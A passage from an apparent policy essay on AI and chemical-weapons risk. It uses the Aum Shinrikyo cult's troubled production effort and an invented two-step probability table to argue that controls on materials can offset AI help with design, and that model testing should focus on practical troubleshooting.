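The cult had great wealth, its own land and companies, and several trained scientists. Its chief chemist found enough published information to make small amounts of the agent fairly quickly. The cult then spent millions of dollars on a large-scale production plant, which had accidents and leaks and never worked as planned. It made the material for the subway attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 Center for a New American Security study. They found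 that the cult had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones, but still had great trouble producing and spreading the chemical ones.

This suggests that written knowledge was the easier part for the cult. Production also left evidence. Neighbours complained about fumes, and investigators found chemical traces near the plant months before the subway attack. The police acted too late, partly because they were reluctant to investigate a religious organisation and because Japan had no specific law against making such weapons. It passed one within weeks of the attack.

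One case gives the argument only limited support. The cult wanted to kill on a huge scale, and someone with a smaller aim might face fewer difficulties. The cult also had unusual resources and operated before most people had internet access. Its production problems did not prevent the attacks.

Knowledge and production are also hard to separate. Some of the plant's problems presumably came from a lack of know-how, and an experienced engineer might have solved them. A language model that could reliably diagnose such faults would help with the part the cult found hardest. The 2025 trial with novices in a biology laboratory did not find a large benefit of this kind, but it did not test trained chemists.

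### A two-step illustration

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person trying to make a chemical weapon has a 0.5 chance of finding a workable design and a 0.02 chance of producing it. If the two steps are independent, the chance of succeeding at both is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, or 1%.

| Situation | Design | Production | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1% |
| AI makes a design certain | 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
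| The same AI, with controls that halve the chance of production | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| AI makes a design certain and doubles the chance of production | 1 | 0.04 | 4% |
| The same AI, with controls that halve the chance of production | 1 | 0.02 | 2% |

In the third row, better controls on materials offset the entire increase from AI. Halving the chance of finding a design would have the same effect, but governments cannot easily make designs hard to find again once capable open-weight models are in circulation. Suppliers can still refuse any new order for materials.

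A probability cannot exceed 1, so an AI that helps only with design can at most double the total in this example. The chance of production starts at 0.02 and has much more room to rise. If AI doubles both probabilities, controls would have to cut the chance of production to a quarter of its new level to bring the total back to 1%. Tests of models should therefore focus particularly on practical troubleshooting, where a small improvement could matter more than a perfect answer about design.

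The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the same training helps people both find a design and produce it. In an extreme case, half of the people can find a design unaided and have a 0.04 chance of producing it, while the other half can do neither. The average chance of production is still 0.02. Without AI, the overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.04, or 2%. If AI gives everyone a design, it stays at 2%, because the people who gain a design cannot produce it. The real effect of design help is probably between no change and a doubling.

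These figures are also per attempt. If AI encouraged twice as many people to try, the expected number of successes would double even if nobody's chances improved. Controls on materials would still help, since suppliers could refuse the new buyers too, but suppliers and police would have more suspicious orders to investigate.
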